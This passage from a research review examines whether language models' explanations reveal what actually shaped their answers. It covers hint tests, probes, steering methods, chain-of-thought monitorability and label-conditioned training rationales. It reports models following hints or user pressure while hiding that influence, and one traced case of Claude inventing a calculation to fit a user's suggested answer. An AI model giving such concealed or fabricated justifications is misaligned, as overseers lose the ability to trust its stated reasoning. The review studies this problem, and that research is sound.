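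A model may also respond to a false record without mentioning it, much as some people noticed a swap and said nothing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that when researchers inserted a contrary answer, newer models often returned to their usual preference without reporting that the answer wasn't theirs.

Even a recorded reason may not have produced the choice. DeepSeek-V3's first reply in the reversal example began with "Choice: B" and gave its reasons afterwards, so the written reasons could not have affected that letter. If the model had corrected the false statement and repeated those reasons, it would have been consistent, but the reasons might still have been a post-hoc rationalization.

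## Justifying an answer that a hint produced

When a model explains a choice, nobody can normally check whether the stated reasons produced it. A hint test allows a partial check. The experimenter adds a suggested answer to the prompt, and if the model's answer changes, the hint is at least one cause of the new answer. A full explanation of that answer should mention the hint.

The test has four steps. The model first answers a multiple-choice question unaided, which gives the verdict v₀. In a new conversation, it gets the same question with a hint that favours a different option y, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, so that v₀ ≠ y and the new verdict v₁ = y. Finally, a person or another model reads each justification for v₁ and records whether it names the hint or gives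 only reasons drawn from the question. The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose justification names the hint) / (all switched answers).

If a hint changes the answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the justifications for 10 of those 40 mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25 percent.

A hint is an assigned label, but a hint test keeps only the items whose verdict changed, which the same-verdict comparison discards. The justification almost has to change with the verdict, so the test measures whether the new justification reveals why the verdict changed.

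In an early version of this test, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues that shifted models' answers, and found that the explanations frequently left the cues out (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). Hints used in this line of work include worked examples that repeat the same answer letter, marks beside one option, and a user's or expert's opinion (Zaman and Srivastava, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint. When models used a hint, the disclosure rate was often below 20 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that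 the improvement soon levelled off.

### How often explanations name the hint

A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) studied explanations given after the answer. They used questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. After a hint changed the model's answer, they asked it, "What were the reasons behind your choice?"

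Of the four kinds of hint, one cited an expert's opinion, one said that the answer came from unauthorised access, one put the answer in a markup tag, and one hid it in a line of code that appeared to grade the question. A language model judged whether each explanation named the hint and relied on it to justify the answer. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters about 93 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed.

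| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 36.1 | 66.3 | 54 | 68 |
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 | 14.1 | 26 | 54 |
| Markup tag | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grading code | 2.8 | 14.4 | 14 | 4 |

The figures for Llama and Qwen are based on 1,000 switched answers per hint, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini on only 50. Even so, every model credited an expert's opinion far more often than a markup tag. Llama credited the hints at similarly low rates when it wrote its own answers instead of choosing a letter, so the multiple-choice format isn't the main cause.

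Some explanations may be right to leave out the hint. A model can change its answer between runs by chance, and if the new answer happens to be the hinted option, the test attributes the switch to the hint. This matters more when switches are rare. With the expert hint, Llama switched to the hinted option on 1,000 of 1,182 questions (85 percent), so chance can explain few of those switches. With the unauthorised-access hint, GPT-4o switched on only 50 of 832 (6 percent). If it would have switched to that option on 2 percent of questions without the hint, about a third of those 50 explanations would have been right not to mention it. Asking each question twice without a hint would show how large this share is.

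The models could often report the hint when asked about it. A second version of the question asked for the "true reason" and told the model to list separately any hint from outside the question. Llama's rate of reporting the unauthorised-access hint rose from 8.6 to 48.3 percent. In those cases the hint was evidently available to the model when it wrote its explanation, but the first question hadn't elicited it. GPT-4o's rate for the expert hint fell from 54 to 42 percent. Alon and colleagues call this paradoxical, but the difference is six explanations out of 50 and could be noise.

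The effect of a hint also depends on who gives it. When Alon and colleagues attributed the suggestion to a taxi driver, Llama switched its answer on about 38 percent of questions and credited the driver in 2.3 percent of its explanations. With a Stanford professor, it switched on about 75 percent and credited the professor in 21.2 percent. A reader would therefore underestimate the taxi driver's influence far more than the professor's. The main test also used Llama and an expert's suggestion, but its disclosure rate was 36.1 percent, so the rate seems to depend on details of the set-up.

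### Steering explanations towards what influenced the answer

Alon and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. It first estimates how much each token of the question, including the hint, contributed to the answer, using an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This gives token i a relevance Rᵢ between 0 and 1. While the model writes its explanation, the method then increases the attention it pays to the relevant tokens. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. If Aᵢ is the attention to token i, the new value is

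A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + αRᵢ,

where α sets the strength of the change. For Llama, α is 0.06, so a hint token with relevance 0.9 and attention 0.01 rises to 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.064. Higher values made the text repetitive. The change applies only in layers 17 to 19, around the point where Llama starts to settle on an answer.

With the plain question about reasons, disclosure rose by 3 to 16 percentage points across the two models and four hints. Llama's rate for the markup tag went from 3.0 to 10.0 percent, and Qwen's for unauthorised access from 14.1 to 29.6 percent. Most explanations still didn't mention the hint, except when it was the expert's opinion. Gains were sometimes larger on other datasets, such as CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where Llama's rate for the markup tag rose from 3 to 35 percent. Choosing α separately for each explanation also helped, but it required generating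 about seven versions.

These results can't show whether the explanations became more faithful or just more likely to mention hints. The hint apparently changed the answer on every test item, so a model that always named the hint as its reason would score 100 percent. Cheah and colleagues avoided this problem by training with a reward for mentioning the inserted text only when it had changed the decision. Alon and colleagues could run their method on questions where the model chose the hinted option even without the hint, and count how often the explanation wrongly gives the hint as the reason. Simpler estimates of relevance, based on attention alone, produced smaller gains, which favours their account because it suggests that boosting just any tokens isn't enough. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so they couldn't try it on GPT-4o or Gemini.

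### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits the hint, because it may only be incomplete. In their own hint test on three small models, the chain of thought left out the hint for at least 80 percent of switched answers in every setting, which is the usual result. They then looked for signs that this reasoning had still affected the answers.

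They separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let c₀ be the chain of thought written without the hint and c₁ the one written with it. The effects on the chance of the hinted answer are

direct effect = M(v = y | x, y, c₀) − M(v = y | x, c₀)

indirect effect = M(v = y | x, c₁) − M(v = y | x, c₀).

The direct effect of a hint is how much the model's chance of giving the hinted answer changes when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much that chance changes when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with reasoning written under the hint. For example, if the chance is 10 percent at first, 30 percent when only the hint is added, and 45 percent when only the reasoning is replaced, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 35 points.

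With a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never named the professor. With a markup tag, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a model that takes the answer from the tag and rationalizes it afterwards. So reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still influence the answer, but it can also mislead the reader. If a hint leads the model to write one-sided reasons, and those reasons then influence its answer, the reader can't see why they were one-sided.

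Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would disclose the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this came close to 90 percent at k = 16. They take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, but it is less impressive than it looks. If each chain independently has a 13.4 percent chance of disclosing the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

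1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.90.

A user who reads one explanation would still miss the hint about 87 percent of the time. The curves for markup tags and marked options stayed nearly flat in the small models, which Zaman and Srivastava count against the idea that disclosure is random. But a very low disclosure rate per chain would also produce a nearly flat curve. At a rate of 0.5 percent, 16 samples give only an 8 percent chance of at least one disclosure. The results are also in doubt because only 36 percent of the chains their judge marked as disclosing a hint did so, and each additional sample gives the judge another chance to make that mistake.

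### Where the reasoning turns

Disclosure rates score each justification as a whole. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in its reasoning a model begins to give in. In August 2026 they tested five models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a flat statement to an appeal to what other people think. A flat statement was the most effective overall. When it came in the same message as the question, GPT-5.4-Mini gave the user's wrong answer in 79 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31 percent.

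Judge models compared the reasoning before and after the pressure and marked the first step that shifted towards the user's answer. On questions about clock faces, 86 to 100 percent of the shifts began in the model's description of the image, which now gave a different time for the same clock. On questions about social stereotypes, most shifts began where the model mentioned the user's belief and deferred to it. Questions about pathology slides produced both patterns.

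Reasoning that defers to the user at least shows the reader where the new answer came from. A changed description of the image is harder to catch because it presents the new answer as something the model saw. The image stayed the same, so the drift extends to the model's account of the evidence.

The evidence on where the reasoning first gave way is weak, though. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand. They agreed closely with the judges on whether the reasoning gave way at all, with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.92 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On where it first gave way, kappa was only 0.28 to 0.48, and the researchers agreed with one another no better. The clock results also rest on very few images, because no model answered more than 17 of the clock questions correctly. Islam and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

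Their follow-up experiment gives firmer evidence about cause. For three of the models, they took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written earlier, left the user's claim in place, and asked only for the final answer. This made 79.2 percent of the answers correct again on mathematics problems with diagrams, but only 31.4 percent on pathology slides. The user's claim therefore seems to affect the answer largely through the written reasoning when the answer takes several steps to derive, and less so when it depends on a quick reading of an image. If the restored reasoning already stated its conclusion, some models may have copied it, which would exaggerate the effect. Deleting the last line of the reasoning before restoring it would test this.

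### Working backwards inside the model

All these tests use a model's text to infer what happened inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one case directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt that said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it.

The researchers mapped which internal features, meaning patterns of activity linked to recognisable concepts, had contributed to that number. The model had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4, dividing it by the 5 it was about to multiply by, to get 0.8. They found no sign that it had calculated the cosine. When they suppressed the features involved, 0.8 became less likely. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one. On a problem the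 model could solve, the square root of 64, it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

This is the clearest available example of a justification built to fit a supplied answer, because the researchers traced the route from the hint to the false step. But it is a single artificial problem, and they already had a good idea of what they would find. Their method also misses some of the model's computation and didn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

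Probes can cover thousands of cases but reveal less about each one. A probe is a classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only cases where the chain of thought did not appear to mention the hint. Before the model began writing, the probes could partly predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one case where it would switch and one where it would not, they ranked the first as more likely to switch 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. When the model gave the hinted answer, these early probes judged whether the hint was responsible about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than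 GPT-5-nano.

A successful prediction may mean that the probe detected uncertainty rather than a decision the model had already made, because a model that is unsure of a question is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the switch. They also traced one model, Qwen3-8B, through its reasoning. A probe's accuracy in identifying the hinted option was 99 percent at the start, near chance in the middle and 95 percent at the end. The early figure is unsurprising because the model had just read the hint. The later rise suggests that the model returned to the hinted option as it approached its answer, without mentioning it.

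To test whether internal activity causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this with decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision from the model's activity before the reasoning began, and pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the chain of thought often contained a justification for the new decision. The prompt contained no label or hint, so the researchers had in effect assigned the answer by changing the model's internal activity.

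Early decisions may not be equally binding in every model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a probe could predict a reasoning model's final answer with some success, but that steering rarely changed it. The paper also gives a plausible reason why models reason post hoc, which is that working everything out again takes computation and adds little when the model is already confident. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes another way to find out when an answer becomes fixed, which is to restart the model from different points in its reasoning and check how often it ends at the hinted answer. How abruptly that rate rises from one point to the next would show whether the hint took effect in one step or gradually.

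### Newer models and harder hints

A model can rationalize a hint silently only if it can use the hint without writing anything down. It can do this with a markup tag that contains the letter C, but it may not be able to with a hint that requires a calculation. Suppose the prompt gives the answer's position as (X + D) mod 4, where the letters stand for numbers starting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C. If the model has to write out this calculation, its written steps show that it used the hint.

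Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this in October 2026 on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (None of these three is its maker's newest model.) They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. They measured the share of all questions on which the model followed the hint without disclosing it, minus the share on which it chose the hinted option when given no hint. Unlike a disclosure rate, this figure also falls when a model follows fewer hints.

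When the hint was a plain answer in a tag, the result was above zero for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the result fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always showed the calculation. Newer models' explanations therefore still sometimes omit the influence of easy hints, to very different degrees.

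Different standards of disclosure for the two kinds of hint complicate the comparison. For a plain hint, the reasoning had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it, while for a harder one it only had to carry out the calculation. A model that worked out a harder hint and then credited its answer to physics would still count as disclosing the hint. Dhoot and colleagues also note that a model might ignore a harder hint because it can't decode it, or because spelling out the calculation makes it less likely to use the result.

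The need for written reasoning doesn't fully explain why models disclose their use of hints either. Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as accurately without written reasoning as with it, and most of the models could do the same with short logic puzzles. Yet when hints took these forms, each model followed them without showing the work on at most 30 percent of questions. The models usually wrote out steps they could have skipped. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training and warn that other training could remove it.

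Their results for OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, show how this might happen. After training on example answers, the model followed a plain hint on 19 percent of questions and did not disclose this in about 43 percent of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it followed the hint on only 15 percent of questions, but the undisclosed share rose to about 57 percent. The model now tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer and present it as its own, instead of reporting the conflict. A final stage of reinforcement learning cut hint-following to 10 percent without significantly changing the undisclosed share.

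## Writing rationales for a known correct label

Developers often make training data by showing a model a question with its correct label and asking for reasoning that leads to that label. Researchers usually call this reasoning a rationale. A model trained on these rationales will later have to reason without the label, so a rationale that depends on knowing it may be a poor example to learn from.

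### Why developers supply the label

People wrote the first rationales of this kind. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected written explanations for a dataset of sentence pairs that already had labels. Annotators highlighted the words that could explain the given label, then wrote an explanation using them, as *NILE* (2020) describes. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model, GPT-J, write the rationales. GPT-J first tried each training question unaided, and they kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. When it got a question wrong, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked again. They removed the mark before training, so the rationale looked as though the model had found the answer by itself.

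Without the second step, GPT-J would have learned nothing from the questions it couldn't answer. Adding it raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. It raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, but it supplied rationales for just 0.5 percent of the training questions in that subject.

Keeping only the unaided rationales that reach the right answer also conditions on the label, though less obviously. If a model followed Bayes' rule, it would produce the same distribution of rationales when given the label as it does unaided when it is right. Real models often deviate from the rule, as the consistency scores for hotel reviews showed, so the two sets can differ. Providing the label helps most on questions that the model rarely gets right. If a model reaches the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 1,000 unaided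 attempts to get one usable rationale. With the label in the prompt, the model can write one on the first attempt.

### Comparing rationales written with and without the label

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the label changes a rationale. They wanted to train small models to judge whether an image makes a message such as "Make coffee at home" persuasive. Four larger models, the teachers, wrote the training rationales. Each prompt contained the image, the message and the correct label (persuasive or unpersuasive), which came from human annotators' ratings.

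To check for post-hoc rationalization, the researchers had the same teachers judge and explain the images without the label. When a teacher's verdict matched the label, they measured how similar this rationale was to the one it wrote when given the label.

They measured similarity in several ways. The cosine between the two texts' SBERT embeddings averaged 91.6 percent. BERTScore gives each token a vector that reflects its context, matches it to the most similar token in the other text, and combines the matches into one score. It averaged 91.8 percent. The wording differed more. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, averaged 40.3 percent.

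The average BERTScore of about 92 percent makes the rationales look more similar than they are. Lee and colleagues also report a rescaled version, in which zero is the typical score for unrelated sentences, and its average is 51.4 percent. The two averages imply that unrelated sentences would score about 83 percent on the original scale, so the rationales are about halfway between unrelated and identical. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two unaided rationales by the same teacher for the same image. If that were also about 92 percent, the label would seem to have little effect, although embedding scores can miss differences in what a text argues.

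The selection of cases matters more. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the teacher reached the correct label unaided. In the cases they left out, the teacher had to defend a verdict it would not have given, and this is where a label should change the reasoning most. They don't report how many cases they excluded with the similarity scores, but the number could be large. Smaller, untrained models from the same four families had a balanced accuracy of only 51 to 65 percent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive and on unpersuasive images, and guessing gives 50 percent.)

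The excluded cases may also be mostly unpersuasive images that the teachers called persuasive. The small models mostly made this error. One from the LLaVA family recognised 99.8 percent of the persuasive images but, judging by its balanced accuracy, only about 1 percent of the unpersuasive ones. In a typical mistake, a model called an image persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found it unpersuasive. If the teachers share this tendency, the comparison contains few cases in which the label made a teacher look for a weakness it had missed.

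### Editing the evidence a rationale cites

In the second test, Lee and colleagues checked whether the evidence in the label-conditioned rationales affected the teachers' own verdicts. For each teacher, they took 100 images that it had judged correctly. GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction for weakening the evidence it cited, and an image-editing model carried out the instruction. In one example from the trained models, the message was about using an exercise ball for balance, and the rationale cited a colourful anatomical figure sitting on the ball. The edit replaced the figure with an ordinary person and kept the ball.

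With x for the original image and message, x* for the edited version and v for the original verdict, the test calculates

log M(v | x) − log M(v | x*).

A positive result means the teacher model became less confident in its verdict. This happened for 74.5 percent of the edits on average, compared with 53.5 percent for visible edits designed to leave the image's persuasiveness unchanged. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma to 26 for Qwen. These figures count any fall in confidence, so they don't show how often a teacher changed its verdict.

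The cited evidence therefore has some bearing on the verdict. But the edits were meant to make the image fit the verdict less well, which should lower any competent judge's confidence, whether or not it had relied on that evidence. A stricter control would weaken equally important evidence that the rationale didn't mention. The test also uses only label-conditioned rationales, so it can't show whether rationales written without the label cite more relevant evidence. Lee and colleagues say they can't rule out post-hoc justification.

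### What the trained models learn

Training on these rationales raised the share of the small models' rationales that supported their verdicts from 90.3 to 99.1 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute this rise to the teachers having written each rationale for a known label. But editing the cited evidence now lowered the models' confidence less often, in 65.7 percent of cases instead of 75.1.

Training also improved the rationales for wrong verdicts. Before training, 40 to 65 percent of wrong verdicts had a rationale that both described the image accurately and supported the verdict. After training, 74 to 81 percent did, close to the 72 to 83 percent for right verdicts, so the quality of a rationale did little to help readers spot errors. Training other student models on rationales written without the correct label would show how much of this effect comes from providing the label.

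Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the influence of a known answer on each token of the reasoning. Their answers are full written responses instead of short labels. If x is the question and H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, the influence of the answer y on a rationale of n tokens is

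(1/n) Σₜ [H(eₜ | x, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) − H(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)].

Suppose a model gives two words equal probability when it doesn't have the answer, an uncertainty of 1 bit. With the answer in the prompt, it gives one word a probability of 90% and the other 10%, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The answer has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty at that token.

Telling the model to keep the answer hidden until the end slightly reduced the number of words the rationales shared with the answer, but the answer's influence on each token rose from 47.5 to 52.5. (On this scale, unaided reasoning is the low reference point and a copy of the answer is the high one.) Peng and colleagues compare this increase to the way people think of a white bear more after being told not to. The rise is modest, but it shows that removing the answer's words from a rationale doesn't necessarily remove the answer's influence.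 Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as planning and evaluation, worked better and lowered the score to 33.3.

Evidence is mixed on how much answer-conditioned rationales harm a student. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after the model was trained on them. Peng and colleagues note that the training data had no mathematics of comparable difficulty, so ordinary forgetting may explain much of the fall. However, a student trained on outline-based rationales from a specially trained teacher scored 44.2, which suggests that the way the rationales were written also mattered. In a more direct comparison, with 16,000 training examples and a test of open-ended questions, students scored only slightly lower when the teacher had seen the answer than when it had reasoned unaided (44.0 versus 45.2 with one teacher, and 35.4 versus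 37.8 with another).

Developers can also use such rationales as examples in a prompt, without any training. In *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 explain charts whose outcomes were already known, such as whether the S&P 500 stock index rose by more than 1 percent the next day. GPT-4o-mini then read rationales for similar charts before making its own predictions. Its F1 score on the financial data was 69.8, compared with 62.5 when it used ordinary examples. But twenty days of market data rarely determine what happens the next day, so GPT-5 could probably have used the same chart to explain a fall.

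### When several labels are defensible

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Sometimes only one label is reasonable, and a justification for another is plainly false. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) gives an example in which the premise is that a man is playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument. The explanation for "entailment" was that drums are a musical instrument, and the explanation for "contradiction" was that a man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument. Zhao and Vydiswaran found that explanation generators tend to write negations for "contradiction" and hedges for "neutral", whether or not the result makes sense.

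Other items have no such giveaway. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) includes one whose premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this position. Annotators split 40, 30 and 30 percent among entailment, neutral and contradiction. One reader could argue that having most pundits on your side is a large following, and another that agreeing with someone on one issue doesn't make you a follower. Keeping only the most common label and having a model explain it would record one of these arguments and lose the other.

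*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, December 2024) used explanations for all three labels to estimate how people's answers would divide. A language model wrote as many explanations as it could for each label, and Chen and colleagues then selected some of them in one of two ways. The "label-free" method used one explanation per label. The "label-guided" method followed the choices of a few human annotators, so if three people had chosen entailment, it used three explanations for entailment. The names are misleading, because in both methods the model wrote each explanation for a label it had been given, and only the selection differed.

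A model then read the selected explanations and estimated how many of 100 annotators chose each label. The table shows the average error, as the percentage of answers that would have to move to another label for the estimate to match the actual counts.

| Explanations supplied | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Generated, label-free | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| Generated, label-guided | 26.6 | 22.6 |
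| Written by people | 26.9 | 22.3 |

Label-guided explanations did about as well as human ones, while label-free explanations helped GPT-4o only slightly and made Llama worse on this measure. A model can explain every label, so the existence of an explanation is weak evidence of how many people would choose that label. Guided selection adds that information because it uses the labels people actually chose.

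People's reasons and labels don't always change together either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had annotators label and explain each hypothesis twice, first with a caption as the premise and then with the photograph it described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, all for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. One annotator chose contradiction both times for a hypothesis about a girl, first because she was playing instead of learning a new program, and then because her parents weren't in the picture.

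In 14 pairs, the label changed but the reason stayed much the same. One annotator chose neutral because the people in the scene "could be in Colorado", then contradiction because there was no evidence that they were. The annotator seems to have moved the boundary between the two labels. These changes aren't explanation drift, because a photograph contains different evidence from its caption. But *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found a similar mismatch between people who labeled the same text. Some annotators disagreed about the label but gave similar explanations.

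Lee and colleagues mostly avoided such cases by training only on images where at least 75 percent of the annotators' votes agreed. They later tested two of the trained models on 246 images on which four annotators had split evenly. The rationales still matched the verdicts in at least 98 percent of cases and described the images about as accurately as before. But weakening the cited evidence lowered confidence in 51.9 percent of cases for Qwen and 50.6 percent for Gemma, down from 74.6 and 69.4 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that no single piece of evidence is decisive in an ambiguous image, though they tested only one training run of each model.

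## What a sound test of explanation drift needs

Few of the studies so far have measured how much a model's justifications vary when the prompt stays the same. A sound test needs this baseline and controls for the other ways adding a label changes the prompt.

### Five conditions

The evidence stays the same throughout. Take a claim that experts have rated false, and ask a model for a verdict with reasons under five conditions:

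- No label: the prompt contains only the claim, the evidence and the request.
- Correct label: the prompt adds "Rating: false".
- Wrong label: the prompt adds "Rating: true".
- Placebo label: the prompt adds "Rating: on file".
- Neutral rewording: the prompt has no label, but it phrases the request differently.

The placebo measures the effect of an official-looking tag regardless of its meaning, and the rewording measures the effect of any harmless change to the prompt. Half the claims should be true and half false. If most were false, "false" would usually be the correct label, and an effect of the word itself could look like an effect of the label being right or wrong.

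A sound test should also change the evidence and check that the justification changes with it. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) tested medical advice with both relevant and irrelevant changes. Changing a patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing a cholesterol reading enough to put the patient in a different risk group should. If a measure of drift doesn't detect the effect of a relevant change, a low score when the label changes is only weak evidence that the justification stayed the same.

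### Excess drift

The researcher samples several justifications in each condition. Write D(a, b) for the average distance between a justification from condition a and one from condition b, and D(a, a) for the average distance between two different samples from condition a. Excess drift is

excess(a, b) = D(a, b) − [D(a, a) + D(b, b)] / 2.

The formula subtracts the spread within both conditions because a label might make the justifications more varied without moving them in any direction.

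In an invented example, the distance within every condition is 0.12.

| Condition | Distance from no-label | Excess drift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Wrong label | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Placebo label | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Neutral rewording | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The correct label changed the justifications no more than a harmless rewording did. The label may have had no influence, or the justifications may already have fit it. The placebo's excess of 0.04 suggests that an official-looking tag has little effect by itself. The wrong label's excess was much larger, at 0.19, so the label's content seems to matter, although some of this drift may come from changed verdicts. The test needs the rewording as a baseline because, if the rewording had also scored 0.31, the wrong label would have had no more effect than a change of phrasing.

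After the subtraction, the correct label has about a sixth of the effect of the wrong one. The raw distances would have made it look like about half.

With the cosine-based distance from the summary study, excess drift has a simple geometric meaning. For embeddings of length 1, that distance is a quarter of the squared distance between the two points. The average squared distance between points from two groups is the variance of each group plus the squared distance between their means. Within one group, it is twice the variance. The variances therefore cancel, leaving

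excess(a, b) = |mₐ − m_b|² / 4,

where mₐ and m_b are the average embeddings in the two conditions. Because this is a squared quantity, the wrong label in the example moved the average embedding about 2.2 times as far as the placebo did, not almost five times. The formula also reveals a blind spot. If a label split the justifications into two opposing groups with the same average as before, the excess would be zero.

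A small excess may be due to chance. Rauba and colleagues test for this without generating any more text. They pool the outputs from two prompts and shuffle them into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. Their measure compares the whole distribution of similarities instead of the average, but the same shuffling works for excess drift.

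Their results show that the step is necessary, because a score well above zero can be consistent with no change at all. They asked GPT-4 a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. The "doctor" role scored 0.22 on their measure, which was not statistically significant, while the "comedian" role scored 0.32, which was.

The shuffling also sets a minimum number of samples. With five samples per condition, there are 252 ways to split the ten texts into two groups of five. Swapping the groups gives the same excess, so the smallest possible p-value for one item is 2/252, about 0.008. With four samples per condition, it is 2/70, about 0.029. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparing four conditions with the no-label condition at the usual 0.05 level then requires a p-value below 0.0125, so a single item needs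 at least five samples per condition. A test that combines many items can use fewer samples per item.

The baseline should come from the same model with the same settings. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) collected varied answers by changing a model's generation settings, using different sizes of the same model, and pooling different models. The models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. The spread among human explanations would therefore probably be too wide a baseline for a model, and could hide real drift.

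### Sampling at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text. The distance within each condition would then be zero and excess drift would equal the raw distance, so repeated sampling might seem unnecessary.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the sampling noise, and the most likely text can still depend on incidental wording. Suppose a model has a 51 percent chance of opening with one reason and a 49 percent chance of opening with another, and a small change to the prompt reverses those odds. With ordinary sampling, the mix of justifications hardly changes. At temperature 0, the model switches from always using the first opening to always using the second, and the rest of the justification changes to follow the new opening.

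*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) repeated experiments on travel destinations at temperature 0. Adding a persona to the prompt had almost the same effect as at temperature 0.2, with an average of 17.6 destinations compared with 17.8. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) found that two nearly identical prompts could lead LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model that filled in justifications for fixed verdicts, to different reasoning and answers. In one case the outputs diverged at the first step, when the model filled a different position for each prompt.

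Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. That order can depend on which other requests the system is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision nearly eliminated the resulting variation in accuracy. Researchers who use a commercial model usually can't choose its precision, so they should run each prompt more than once even at temperature 0.

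### What each measure detects

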